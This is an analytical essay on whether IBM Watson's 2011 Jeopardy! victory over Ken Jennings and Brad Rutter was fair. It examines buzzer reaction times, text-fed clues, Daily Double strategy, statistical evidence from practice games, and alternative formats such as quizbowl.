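# Was IBM Watson's Jeopardy! win fair? The buzzer, the format and the question of understanding

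## The match, the rules and how Watson took part

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In a match that aired in February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful human players in the show's history. People began arguing about the win almost at once. Some players, journalists and researchers attributed it to the machine's perfectly timed buzzing, to its receiving the clues as text, and to the rules of the show. IBM's researchers saw the win as an advance in getting computers to handle ordinary language. Much of the argument depends on small details of how the game works and how Watson took part.

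IBM had wanted a public challenge to follow Deep Blue, its chess computer, which defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess has strict rules and a finite, if enormous, number of moves, but David Ferrucci, the project's leader, points out that many *Jeopardy!* clues are quirky and playful in ways that people understand and machines do not. His group still concluded at the end of 2006 that a computer could meet the challenge in three to five years.

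### The game

Three contestants play for dollar scores on a board of 30 clues, with five clues in each of six categories. Clue values run from $200 to $1,000 in the first round and from $400 to $2,000 in the second, according to *Jeopardy! Rules Explained*. A player picks a category and a value, the clue appears on the board, and the host (Alex Trebek, in 2011) reads it aloud. The clue is a statement, and the response has to be a question. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's technical account of the system, gives the example of a clue about a drug that relieves the symptoms of ADD with relatively few side effects. The correct response is "What is Ritalin?" Category titles can be plain, like "History", or puns, like "tutu much" for clues about ballet.

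A player who responds correctly gains the clue's value and chooses the next square. After a wrong response, the player loses the same amount and the other two players can try the clue. There is no penalty for staying silent. A good player therefore needs to know the answer and to judge how likely it is to be right.

Contestants may not use their handheld buzzers while the host is reading. When the host finishes, a staff member offstage clicks a button that switches on lights beside the board, according to Mental Floss' *Why Those Jeopardy! Buzzers Are Even More Anxiety-Producing Than They Look*. This enable signal activates the buzzers, and the first player to press wins the right to respond and has five seconds to speak. If a player presses too early, the system locks out that player's buzzer for about a quarter of a second, which is long enough for someone else to buzz in. A quarter of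 a second is the usual figure and the one given in the *New York Times* report on the match, Markoff (2011), *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, but Ferrucci and colleagues put it at half a second and Jennings, on his own website, at about a fifth.

On many clues, two or three players think they know the answer and try to buzz in. Timing alone then decides who responds.

Players don't use the buzzer for two kinds of clue. One square in the first round and two in the second hide a Daily Double, which only the player who picks it may answer. Before seeing the clue, that player bets at least $5 and at most their whole score or the highest clue value on the board, whichever is larger. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single, usually harder clue for everyone. The players see the category, write down their bets in secret, see the clue, and have 30 seconds to write a response. Whoever has the most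 money afterward wins.

### From clue to spoken answer

Watson could not see or hear, and it had no internet connection during play. All its source material was already in its memory: encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles, literary works and a good deal of related text that the team had collected from the web.

Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to show how their software, DeepQA, arrived at an answer. In a televised game, Watson would have received the text of such a clue over a network cable at the moment it appeared on the board. In *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, a guide for viewers, IBM researcher Gondek stresses that this was also when the words hit the human players' retinas. The host then took between one and six seconds to read the clue aloud, about three on average, and both Watson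 and the human players had that time to work out an answer.

The software first parsed the sentence. It looked for the word that indicates the type of answer, which here is only "he", and for the part of the clue that the answer could replace to make a complete statement. If a clue contained several facts, the software could split the clue and work on each part separately.

Several search engines then went through the stored documents while other programs queried databases, and together they produced several hundred candidate answers. The team deliberately made the search broad because no later step could recover an answer that it had missed. In testing, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Simple lookup would not have been enough, since Watson could find the answer directly in a curated database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

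A quick filter cut the candidates to roughly 100. The software then searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the words of the clue, and collected passages that might support it. One passage for the pardon clue reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. A program that counted shared words gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly identical scores, because both names are in the same sentence. A program that compared grammatical structure separated them, because the answer had to be the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a comparison of dates eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

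Finally, the software merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into one ranking. The weights for combining the scores came from machine learning on old clues with known answers. The output was a list of answers, each with a confidence, or estimated probability of being correct. An early version took two hours per clue on a single processor. By the time of the match, the work ran in parallel on 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and took about three seconds, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

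Watson normally tried to buzz if its confidence in its top answer was above about 50 percent, but this threshold could change with the state of the game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a player with just under half the leader's score on the last clue before Final Jeopardy. That player may have to buzz however unsure they are of the answer, because a leader with more than double the next score can't be caught in Final Jeopardy. If the player has just over half the leader's score, the best strategy is not to buzz at all.

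When the host finished reading, the staff member's click turned on the lights for Jennings and Rutter and simultaneously sent Watson an electronic message. If Watson had finished computing and its confidence was high enough, it triggered a solenoid, an electromagnetic plunger that IBM called a mechanical thumb. The plunger pressed the button on the same type of buzzer that the other two were holding. The most heated part of the later dispute was about how long this took and whether a person could match it.

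If Watson buzzed in first, an operator decided when it spoke, so that it would not talk over the host, but had no influence on what it said. A text-to-speech program read out the response. Watson chose its own squares and placed its own bets. IBM explained in a blog post on the first evening that Watson received the correct answer as text after each clue, but not its opponents' wrong answers. This feedback helped it work out what a category was about. Tesauro and colleagues found that its accuracy rose by about 4 percent from the first clue in a category to the last.

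### The match

Before the broadcast, Watson played 128 practice games against former contestants in a replica studio, with clues from episodes that had not yet aired. Tesauro and colleagues report the results. Watson won 47 of the first 73 games, played from October 2009 to March 2010 against ordinary contestants, most of whom had appeared on the show only once or twice. In the fall of 2010, an improved Watson won 39 of the other 55 games (71 percent) against people who had reached at least the semifinals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

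Jennings and Rutter were better still. Jennings had won 74 games in a row and about $2.5 million in 2004, and Rutter had won about $3.2 million, more than anyone else in the show's history. They played Watson on January 14, 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM had built a set there because the machine was too bulky to ship easily to California. IBM executives and clients made up much of the audience. The match aired on February 14, 15 and 16.

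The match consisted of two games with the scores added together. The first evening covered only the opening round of the first game, which left time for segments about the technology. Watson and Rutter finished that round tied. On the second evening, Watson pulled far ahead in the Double Jeopardy round, where it found both Daily Doubles and answered them correctly. It then missed Final Jeopardy but lost only $947.

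The second game, which filled the third evening, was much closer. According to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*, Jennings led for most of it. Markoff reports that Watson secured the match only late in the game, when it found a Daily Double in the category "Nonfiction". IBM's researchers conceded to him that if Jennings had won another key Daily Double, the match might have come down to the last clue.

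It did not. The Register (2011) published the scores before Final Jeopardy and each player's bet:

| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first evening | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| End of game one | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Game two, before Final Jeopardy | $23,440 | $18,200 | $5,600 |
| Final bet (all three were right) | $17,973 | $1,000 | $5,600 |
| End of game two | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
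| Match total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Jennings could still have overtaken Watson in the second game by doubling his score, but not over the two games combined. Watson's odd-looking bet was just small enough to protect its overall lead. If Watson had missed the clue and Jennings had bet everything and got it right, Watson would have finished with $41,201 and Jennings with $41,200. Jennings bet little, which kept second place safe from Rutter. He added to his written response a line adapted from *The Simpsons* that welcomed "our new computer overlords".

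The dollar scores decided only the ranking, which carried fixed prizes of $1 million for first place, $300,000 for second and $200,000 for third. IBM split its prize between two charities, World Vision and World Community Grid, and Jennings and Rutter each gave away half of theirs.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People who argue about the match use the word "fair" in at least three ways and often switch between them. Some mean that every player should have the same equipment. Jennifer McTighe, an IBM spokeswoman, gave this kind of reason for Watson's physical buzzer in the Los Angeles Times' *IBM computer named Watson will battle ‘Jeopardy’ champs for $1 million* (2011). She said that a human has to hit a button, so Watson should have to do the same to make the game as fair as possible.

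Others take fairness to mean an equal chance, which identical equipment does not guarantee to players with different bodies. A contestant with arthritis can hold the same buzzer as everyone else and still lose most contested buzzes. Watson's opponents had to move their thumbs to buzz, while Watson used a plunger on a wire. In The New Yorker (2011), the orthopedic surgeon Scott Wolfe described an experiment that tracks soldiers' brain waves while they wait for a particular tone and press a buzzer when they hear it.

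A contest may also be unfair as a measurement, if it does not measure what its organizers or admirers say it does. Even when two players compete on equal terms, the result might be poor evidence of which one knew more. Jennings writes that in ordinary games between humans, most contestants can answer most of the clues, and victory usually goes to "the smoothest thumb". Months before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that a player's final earnings often do not reflect how well that player answered questions, because a few bets can change the total so much, and that one or two games are too few to measure a system's ability. Whether this counts against the match depends on what one claims the match showed. Speed was part of IBM's stated aim, which was a computer that could rival a human's ability to answer questions "with speed, accuracy and confidence". Ferrucci, recalling the headlines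 afterward, described the result more broadly, as a machine outdoing expert humans at answering all sorts of questions in ordinary language.

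## Buzzer speed: how large the advantage was

Critics of the match claim that all three players knew the answers to most of the clues. If so, most clues went to whoever pressed first. Watson pressed faster and more consistently than any person can, so it usually pressed first, and the final scores measured speed more than knowledge. Jennings made much of this argument himself in a February 2011 essay for Slate, excerpted in Discover's *What Is Champion?* He wrote that a precisely triggered solenoid only magnifies the advantage that a quick thumb already gives in games between people. He had expected to need some lucky breaks just to keep up.

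### How many clues turned into a race

Records of old games show who answered each clue, but not who else pressed a buzzer. To simulate Watson's opponents, IBM's researchers had to infer how often people try to buzz. Tesauro and colleagues took more than 150,000 ordinary clues from J! Archive, a fan-run database of past episodes, and counted how often each of seven possible outcomes occurred, from nobody buzzing to all three players answering wrongly. They then ran simulations with many settings until the simulated outcomes matched the real ones, which gave them a model of an average contestant. They made two stronger models, based on the 100 best players in the database and on the ten best, and estimated Watson's buzzability against two opponents of each kind.

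| Human opponents | Clues they try for | Right when they answer | Watson's buzzability against two of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | about 80% |
| The 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| The ten best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 70% |

By these estimates, one of the ten best players could respond correctly to about 78 of every 100 clues if nobody else were buzzing, compared with about 53 for an average contestant. Assuming for simplicity that players decide independently whether to try, at least two of three top-ten players would try for about 94 percent of the clues, compared with about 66 percent for three average contestants. The critics' starting point therefore fits this match much better than it fits an ordinary episode. Watson may have tried for fewer clues than Jennings and Rutter did, but whenever it tried, there was about a 98 percent chance that at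 least one of two top-ten opponents was trying too.

The show has since begun to release its own counts of buzzer attempts. Claire McNear wrote about them in a September 2025 Slate article, *Jeopardy!'s Most Infamous Moment Haunted the Show's Fans, Its Stars*. In passages that readers quoted on Hacker News, she calls the Watson match "essentially rigged" because of the computer's reaction time. She also reports that some contestants, especially the strongest, try to buzz in on many more clues than others do. She concludes that the buzzer still matters, but much less than people had thought, and that knowledge matters more.

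IBM's estimates support this. If everyone were equally skilled with the buzzer, a top-ten player facing two average contestants would be first on about 44 percent of all clues, and each opponent on about 27 percent, only because the stronger player tries more often. Matthew Riggle, a champion in 2026, had been first on 41 percent (47 of 114), according to The Jeopardy! Fan, a website that keeps statistics on the show. Among people, then, differences in timing are usually small enough that differences in knowledge still affect who buzzes first. McNear's two points are compatible because Watson's timing was not close to a person's.

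### Reacting and anticipating

Watson needed about 5 to 10 milliseconds to press its buzzer after receiving the enable signal. A person who waits for the light before pressing needs about 190 milliseconds.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) looked at reaction times before a tournament in which Jennings and Rutter, by then in their forties, played a younger champion, James Holzhauer. Aging had slowed the older men by a few hundredths of a second at most. An expert told the newspaper that this mattered far less than being better at the game, although among three players this good even a slight edge might decide some clues. Jennings said he could feel the difference. Watson's lead over a person reacting to the light was several times larger, at around 180 milliseconds.

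Good players, however, don't wait for the light. They listen to the host's voice and try to press just as the buzzers open. With perfect timing, they press within a few milliseconds of the signal and beat Watson, which could only react to it. IBM based its reply to critics on this, and added that Watson had no answer ready when the buzzers opened on 5 to 10 percent of clues. Some IBM researchers even said that the humans had the advantage, according to DailyFinance's *Hot-Buzzer Topic* (2011), an interview with Rutter. Rutter replied that they sounded more like "politicians than scientists" and that their comments were technically true "but highly misleading".

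His reason was that people can rarely time it that well. A player who anticipates the light will often press too early and be locked out, a risk Watson never ran. The signal is also hard to predict because a person sends it. During Jennings's winning streak in 2004, the show replaced the buzzer operator whose timing he had grown used to. The Ringer (2021) quotes his complaint in his memoir, *Brainiac*, that the new operator's timing was very different and "varies more from question to question".

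If Watson pressed 10 milliseconds after the signal, a person had to press within those 10 milliseconds to beat it. A player whose presses fell evenly across a tenth of a second, centered on the signal, would beat Watson one time in ten. Half the presses would come too early and bring a lockout, and the other four in ten would come too late. The player could aim a little later to avoid lockouts, but the winning window would still be 10 milliseconds.

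When Watson was about to press at full speed, a human player lost no more by pressing early than by pressing late. The lockout for early presses mattered on the other clues, where Watson stayed silent or was slow and the two humans were racing each other. The players could not know in advance which kind of clue they were facing.

Jennings also overstated his case. In a New York Daily News article quoted by DailyFinance, he wrote that if Watson "knows the answer, it makes the perfect buzz. Every single time." But Markoff reports that Watson could press in as little as 10 milliseconds when it was highly confident and took longer when it was less sure. Ferrucci told him that in those less certain cases the machine "sort of wants to get beaten", so that it doesn't look stupid. The humans therefore had their best chances to win a contested buzz on clues that were difficult for Watson, though Jennings's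 description was close to the truth on clues where Watson was nearly certain.

At the time, both sides were milder than the later exchange suggests. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that Watson had benefited from the buzzer. The two players told him that its speed was not necessarily an unfair advantage, and Rutter added that he had beaten it a couple of times. Elsewhere, Rutter said more bluntly, "It was its buzzer that killed us." In 2015 Jennings still attributed part of Watson's success to superhuman speed on the buzzer, according to Terp, the University of Maryland's magazine. These statements are consistent, because a contestant can think both that the buzzer decided the match and that the machine was entitled to use it.

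### What the speed was worth in clues

Buzzability, the share of contested buzzes a player wins, comes closer than reaction times to showing how many clues the advantage was worth. Tesauro and colleagues first estimated it from informal games against IBM researchers and then refined it using the practice games. With three equally fast players, each would win a third of the buzzes that all three contest. IBM estimated that Watson would win 70 percent against two of the ten best humans. That is a large advantage, but the humans could still expect to win three in ten between them. Watson's buzzability fell as its opponents got stronger, as one would expect if the best players are good at anticipating when they can buzz.

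The following calculation uses IBM's figures but is not IBM's own. It gives each human a weight of 1 and Watson a weight of 4.67. It assumes that a player's chance of buzzing first is their weight divided by the total weight of everyone who tries. Against two humans, Watson's chance is 4.67/6.67, or 70 percent, which matches the estimate. Against one, it is 4.67/5.67, or 82 percent.

Now take a clue that Watson tries for, and suppose that each human independently tries for 85.5 percent of clues. Both humans try 73.1 percent of the time, exactly one tries 24.8 percent of the time, and neither tries 2.1 percent of the time. Watson's overall chance of being first is then

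0.731 × 0.70 + 0.248 × 0.82 + 0.021 × 1 ≈ 0.74.

With equal buzzers, it would be

0.731 × 1/3 + 0.248 × 1/2 + 0.021 × 1 ≈ 0.39.

Watson's speed would let it buzz in first on about 74 of every 100 clues it tried for, instead of 39.

If Watson had known exactly as much as each of its opponents and had tried for 85.5 percent of the clues, its buzzer speed would have made it first on about 36 of the 57 clues open to the buzzer in a game. Each human would have been first on 10 or 11. Even if Watson had known far less than they did and had tried for only about 45 percent of the clues, it would still have been first about as often as each of them. Its lead in dollars over Jennings and Rutter is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it knew more than they did.

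The calculation treats the contestants' attempts as independent, but people tend to know the same things. IBM put the correlation between two humans' attempts at about 0.2, though including it changes the results by only about one clue in 100. Using a single weight for Watson is a bigger simplification, because its speed depended on its confidence. Seventy percent is probably too low for clues it knew well and too high for clues it was unsure of. The calculation also leaves out the dollar values of the clues, the penalties for wrong answers and the effect of choosing the next square, so it can't show how often Watson would have won with equal buzzers. That would take a full simulation like the one Tesauro and colleagues built, in which buzzability is one of the settings.

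Jennings and Rutter also had to compete with each other. A blogger at Superverbose (2011) pointed out that they tended to split the points when Watson left a clue alone. The same weights give a rough estimate of how much this hurt each player's chances. When Watson was trying for a clue, a human who also tried would be first about 15 percent of the time, and removing the other human would raise that only to 18 percent. When Watson was not trying, removing the other human would raise the chance from 57 percent to 100 percent.

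Jennings also had an advantage on the buzzer during his 2004 streak. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that he was first on about 60 percent of clues, well above the 44 percent that a player of top-ten standard would reach against average contestants with no advantage in timing. To reach 60 percent, Jennings would have needed about two and a half times an average opponent's chance of winning a contested buzz, unless he tried for even more clues than IBM's model assumes. Watson's buzzability of 80 percent against two average contestants corresponds to eight times an average opponent's chance. The rules had always allowed one player to be much better on the buzzer than the others, but Watson's advantage was about three times as large as the one that had helped Jennings win 74 games.

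### What happened on the three evenings

Watson was most dominant in the Double Jeopardy round of the first game, which aired on the second evening. Jennings picked the first clue, but Watson buzzed first and went on to give seven correct responses in a row, according to IEEE Spectrum. Markoff and the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011) report that Watson buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues.

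That count appears to include the two Daily Doubles, for which nobody buzzes. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Jennings and Rutter gave only five correct responses between them. All three players missed one clue, about art history. This leaves 24 correct responses for Watson, two of them on Daily Doubles. So Watson won the buzz on 22 of the 28 clues that required buzzing, or 23 if it was also first on the clue that everyone missed, which is about 80 percent either way.

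This is more than we would expect from the buzzer alone. Even if Watson had tried for all 28 clues, we would expect it to get about 21 by the weights above. Rutter offered an explanation unrelated to speed. He told DailyFinance that several categories that evening happened to suit Watson because their clues were concrete and factual.

Watson's score in this round is fairly good evidence of what it knew, because a fast buzzer can't supply a correct response. It got at least 24 of the 30 clues right, or 80 percent. That is about what IBM's estimates imply for one of the ten best human players, although this was Watson's best round and not a typical one. The scores are very little evidence of what Jennings and Rutter knew, because they had the chance to give only five answers between them. By the same estimates, each would have known about 23 of the 30.

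The plunger worked the same way on the other two evenings, when the results were much closer. On the first evening, Rutter beat Watson to the opening clue. Watson then gave 11 correct responses in the 15 clues before the commercial break, one of them on a Daily Double, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*. After the break it made several mistakes, Rutter took a substantial lead, and Watson drew level only toward the end of the round. A member of the Watson team says of the second game, in a video on MIT OpenCourseWare, "We struggled some at the beginning." Watson needed a late run of correct responses to pass Jennings.

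The buzzer did not change, so it can't explain these swings. They depended on how well the clues suited Watson's software, its confidence in its answers, who found the Daily Doubles, and luck. The 55 practice games against former champions are a steadier measure. Watson's estimated buzzability in those games was 73 percent, but it chose the next square only 50 percent of the time. The player who responds correctly normally chooses next, so that figure is roughly Watson's share of the correct responses. The share was lower than its buzzability because Watson did not buzz when its confidence was low, and the humans could answer those clues. It was still well above the one-third that three evenly matched players would average.

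## Text-only clues and the rest of the format

Fast buzzing helped Watson only if it had an answer by the time the host finished reading the clue, and some critics thought that receiving the clues electronically also gave it a head start in finding one. John Breeden, who ran the testing lab of the trade publication GCN, wrote that this made the contest unequal and that Watson should have to listen to the host. He argued that Watson knew its answer before the host had finished, while Jennings and Rutter were still taking in the words.

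But Jennings and Rutter did not have to listen either. They could read the clue on the board from the moment Watson received it, as a deaf contestant could have. The cable made up for Watson's inability to see more than its inability to hear. Software could already read large printed capitals from a screen in 2011, so a camera would have made the match look fairer without changing much.

A post from UMBC, a university in Maryland, raises a subtler version of the complaint. The host starts reading as soon as the clue appears, and people find it hard to follow two streams of words at once. The writer could rarely understand a clue faster than the host spoke it, and suspected that the champions had the same trouble. Strong players may not have this problem. Greg Lindsay, who beat Watson in all three of his practice games, says in McKinsey's *Changing the game* that he habitually read a clue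 in two seconds or less.

A head start in reading also matters less than it seems, because nobody can buzz until the host finishes. If two players both have the answer by then, having it first is no advantage. In *Nova’s documentary on IBM’s Jeopardy machine*, the journalist Stephen Baker explains that people can sense they know something, buzz, and recall the answer afterward. Watson had to finish its calculations before it could buzz.

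Short clues were a problem for Watson because it needed about three seconds to find an answer, but the host could read a clue of a few words in about one, so the buzzers opened while Watson was still searching. A short clue also gave Watson fewer words to search with and fewer facts to check each candidate answer against.

IBM considered speech recognition at first. According to Baker, the extra difficulty helped scare research teams away from the project, and dropping speech recognition made the job simpler. Gondek told Morgan (2011), in *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs*, that parsing sentences, finding responses and planning strategy were hard enough without having to recognize the speech of three different people. That is a fair reason for a project about the meaning of language, but it means Watson had a narrower task than the humans did.

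Watson was also at a disadvantage because it could not time its buzz by the host's voice or hear its opponents' answers. On the first evening, Jennings incorrectly answered a $1,000 clue with "the 1920s." Watson then buzzed in, gave the same answer and also lost $1,000. Morgan believes Watson repeated an opponent's wrong answer only once in the three days.

Watson also could not use hints from its opponents' wrong answers, while Jennings and Rutter could use hints from Watson's. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of a clue about a New Jersey university, which has only two likely answers. Once a player has wrongly said Princeton, the next can be confident of Rutgers. Overall, receiving only text probably gave Watson no great advantage.

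### Clues, auditions and venue

The show left out picture and sound clues, as it does for contestants who are blind or deaf, according to Gondek. A commenter on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) thought this reasonable, since the aim was to play under the show's usual rules. Aaronson replied that if Watson could have reasonable accommodations, the humans could have been accommodated too, with a fighting chance on the buzzer. His reply is a good one, because once the organizers had adjusted the game for one player's limitations, they could not defend the buzzer merely by citing the usual rules.

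The choice of clues could have favored either side. IBM worried that the show's writers would exploit Watson's weaknesses and turn the quiz into a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. According to Baker's *Final Jeopardy*, a book about the project, relations between IBM and the show became so bad in May 2010 that they almost canceled the match. They agreed to have a third party pick the clues at random from episodes that had been written but never broadcast, so that nobody could tailor them to Watson or against it.

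With random selection, the categories still depended on luck, and the clues were not hard enough for players this good. Another commenter on Aaronson's blog complained that clues from the general pool were so easy that any competent player would have done as well as Jennings and Rutter. That is an exaggeration, but easy clues do lead to more races on the buzzer.

LeeAundra Keany, in *Jeopardy Champion*, objected that Watson would never have passed an audition. When she tried out in 2005, applicants had to get 35 of 50 questions right on a timed written test and then show some personality in a practice round. Gondek says that Watson did pass the show's contestant test. It would presumably have failed the personality part, which has nothing to do with knowledge.

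Her point about practice is more serious. Human contestants go home when they lose, whereas IBM's engineers could study each of Watson's 42 defeats in 128 practice games and improve the software. But Jennings and Rutter had at least as much experience of the real show, as Keany concedes, and Jennings had also lost to good opponents. Adam Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, notes that Rutter had beaten Jennings in three straight games in an earlier tournament. The show also held Watson back at first by deliberately giving it weaker opponents, Lindsay writes. Practice made Watson a better player, but good preparation by one side doesn't make a contest unfair.

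Complaints about the venue were mostly about taste. Discover's *I'll take corporate stiffs on cheesy sets for 200* mocked the corporate speakers and dull décor. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that his project team was in the audience. A partisan crowd could unsettle Jennings and Rutter but not Watson. However, there is no evidence that the crowd changed any scores, and it had no control over the clues or buzzers.

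One complaint was that the two humans had to split the clues Watson missed. A commenter on Aaronson's blog replied that Watson's $77,147 exceeded the humans' combined $45,600, but Watson's buzzer speed had inflated that gap. In *What's up with Watson?*, a set of replies to readers, the journalist Baker reports that both men would have preferred to face two Watsons instead of one Watson and each other.

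The buzzer weights from the previous section suggest that they were right. If Watson tries for 65 percent of the clues and each human for 85.5 percent, Watson would be first on about 48 percent of all clues in the match as IBM staged it, and each human on 26 percent. A single human facing two identical Watsons would be first on about 35 percent, and each Watson on 30 percent. The two machines would stay silent on the same clues and split the others.

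### Daily Doubles and betting

Watson had information about where Daily Doubles had usually been in the past, which gave it an advantage unrelated to answering clues. Daniel Reeves, who blogs as dreeves, called this "a bit lame" in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (2011).

Tesauro and colleagues took the locations from about 3,000 old episodes. Daily Doubles were usually in the bottom three rows and almost never in the top one, and they appeared most often in the first column. Watson started with these frequencies and updated them after every clue. In the first round, which has one Daily Double, opening an ordinary square *j* changes the probability for any other square *i* to

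p(i) / (1 − p(j)).

If two squares each have a 10 percent chance of hiding a Daily Double and one turns out to be ordinary, the other's chance rises to 0.10/0.90, or about 11 percent. Watson chose squares mainly by this probability, with a small bonus for those where it was likely to answer correctly and so choose the next square.

When it found a Daily Double, it picked the bet that gave it the best estimated chance of winning the game:

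p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet).

Here p is Watson's chance of answering correctly, which it estimated from its results on earlier clues in the category. V is its chance of winning from the resulting scores, as estimated by a neural network trained on millions of simulated games. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents $4,200 each, and it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. The program estimated p at 75 percent and calculated that the best bet was about $9,300. IBM's limits on risk reduced this to $6,700, still very bold by human standards. Human contestants bet an average of $2,870 on the last Daily Double of a game, while IBM's simulations recommended $6,220.

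These methods made a large difference in Tesauro and colleagues' simulations. Watson won 50 percent of games with simple rules for betting, choosing squares and buzzing near the end of a game, and 70 percent with the optimized ones. They also tested the choice of squares separately, keeping Watson's knowledge of the answers the same, in two-game matches against models of the ten best human players. Watson found 32 percent of the Daily Doubles and won 62.1 percent of matches when it worked through the board from left to right and top to bottom, compared with 56 percent and 71.4 percent when it used the method from its television games.

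In the real match, Watson found five of the six Daily Doubles. At its simulated average of 56 percent, it would do that well or better in only about one match in six. Morgan's running record of the scores includes the bets:

| Round | Found by | Bet | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game one, first round | Watson | $1,000 | Right |
| Game one, second round | Watson | $6,435 | Right |
| Game one, second round | Watson | $1,246 | Right |
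| Game two, first round | Jennings | $3,600 | Right |
| Game two, second round | Watson | $2,127 | Wrong |
| Game two, second round | Watson | $367 | Right |

The five Daily Double bets earned Watson a total of only $6,921, and it lost money on the two in the second round of game two. They mattered more because they kept Jennings from betting. When Watson found the last Daily Double, Jennings led that game $17,000 to $15,073. If he had found it, bet everything and been right, he would have cut Watson's overall lead from about $29,000 to $12,000, with Final Jeopardy still to come.

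Hunting for Daily Doubles is a legitimate skill in *Jeopardy!*, since people can do it too and the old episodes are public. Lindsay, trailing late in his third game against Watson, searched the board for the remaining Daily Double, found it and went on to win. No human could do Watson's calculations on stage, but calculating better is not cheating. Watson's advantage in strategy does make the final score a worse measure of question answering, because better strategy can add 20 percentage points to a player's chance of winning without any more correct answers. As a simple remedy, Reeves suggested placing the Daily Doubles at random.

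### How much one match can show

Watson's practice record of 47 wins in 73 games and then 39 in 55 against former champions is much better evidence of its strength than the televised match. Given the margin of error for 55 games, Watson's true win rate against such champions was probably between 59 and 83 percent. If all three players had been equally good, Watson would have won about 18 of the 55, give or take three or four, so luck can't plausibly explain 39 wins.

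One match can't separate those possibilities nearly as well. If the three players were equally good, Watson would win one time in three. IBM's simulations gave it a 71 percent chance against opponents as good as the ten best humans. So a win was only about twice as likely if IBM was right as if the players were equal. Morgan reports that Jennings beat Watson in a full practice game that January.

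The size of the win is somewhat stronger evidence than the win alone. Watson finished more than $53,000 ahead of Jennings, but it gained about $31,700 in a single round, the second of game one. The practice games are also limited evidence, because the opponents were weaker than Jennings and Rutter and the results reflect Watson's buzzer and strategy as well as its answers.

### Fairer contests

Aaronson proposed dropping the buzzers and letting the contestants take turns. He thought Watson would still have done amazingly well, but the contest would have been closer and more interesting. Turn-taking would remove the race to buzz, but each player would face different clues, only about 40 over two games, so one player might get an easier set.

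He also suggested delaying Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second. Players who wait for the signal would still usually be too slow, because human reaction time is about 190 milliseconds, but players who anticipate it would have about 110 milliseconds in which to beat Watson instead of 10. A player whose presses vary by up to 50 milliseconds either way could aim slightly after the signal, avoid lockouts and still beat Watson every time.

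Reeves proposed treating everyone who pressed within the first fraction of a second as tied and choosing among them at random. By the figures in the previous section, Watson would then have won the buzzer on about 39 of every 100 clues it tried for, instead of 74. His simpler alternative was to abolish the lockout and count an early press as if it came exactly when the buzzers opened. That would have given the humans the advantage unless Watson could press early too.

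A written test would be the most direct way to compare knowledge. Everyone would answer every clue, with no buzzing, no Daily Doubles and no player limited to the clues that others left unanswered. But the test would have to be long. If one player can answer 85 percent of clues and another 80 percent, each would have to answer about 440 before a gap of that size could be distinguished from chance. The televised match had 122. The test would also make poor television, and unless it penalized wrong answers, it would not measure whether players know when to stay silent.

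Quizbowl also uses a buzzer, but buzzing first depends more on knowledge than it does in *Jeopardy!* Each question is several sentences long and moves from obscure hints to obvious ones, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about an opera. The first clue is that its librettist played a character whose dying wish is a glass of wine. The last sentence asks for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Someone who knows the history of *The Magic Flute* can answer after the first sentence, while someone who has only heard of it must wait for the last.

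Players with different knowledge will therefore often buzz several seconds apart. Watson's lead of about 180 milliseconds over a person reacting to a light is less than the time it takes to say most words. Watson would still buzz first if both players recognized the same hint at the same moment, but this would decide far fewer questions. Interrupting too soon is also risky, because a wrong answer loses points and lets the other side hear the rest of the question.

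Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, call quizbowl the "gold standard" of trivia formats and the *Jeopardy!* buzzer a gimmick for television. Their main argument is statistical. A question that everyone or nobody can answer does not help tell players apart. In their simulations, separating two close competitors took about 2,500 questions if every question was useful and 15,000 if only a quarter were. They argue that nearly every quizbowl question is useful because, even when all the players would eventually get it right, when they buzz shows how much they know.

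Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is an author of both papers and helps to build quizbowl systems, so he is not a neutral judge. The argument is still convincing, at least about the buzzer. Quizbowl does not remove every shortcut, however. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a question that all their programs answered after one sentence, because an old question in their training data had used nearly the same words. Quizbowl is also less fun to watch, because viewers at home don't hear the rest of a question when a player interrupts it.

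Rodriguez and colleagues, who have organized public matches between people and computers since 2015, report these results:

| Year | Computer system | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The researchers' own | Organizers of a national high school tournament | Tie |
| 2015 | The researchers' own | Ken Jennings | Computer won |
| 2016 | The researchers' own | Team at the same high school tournament | Humans won, 345–145 |
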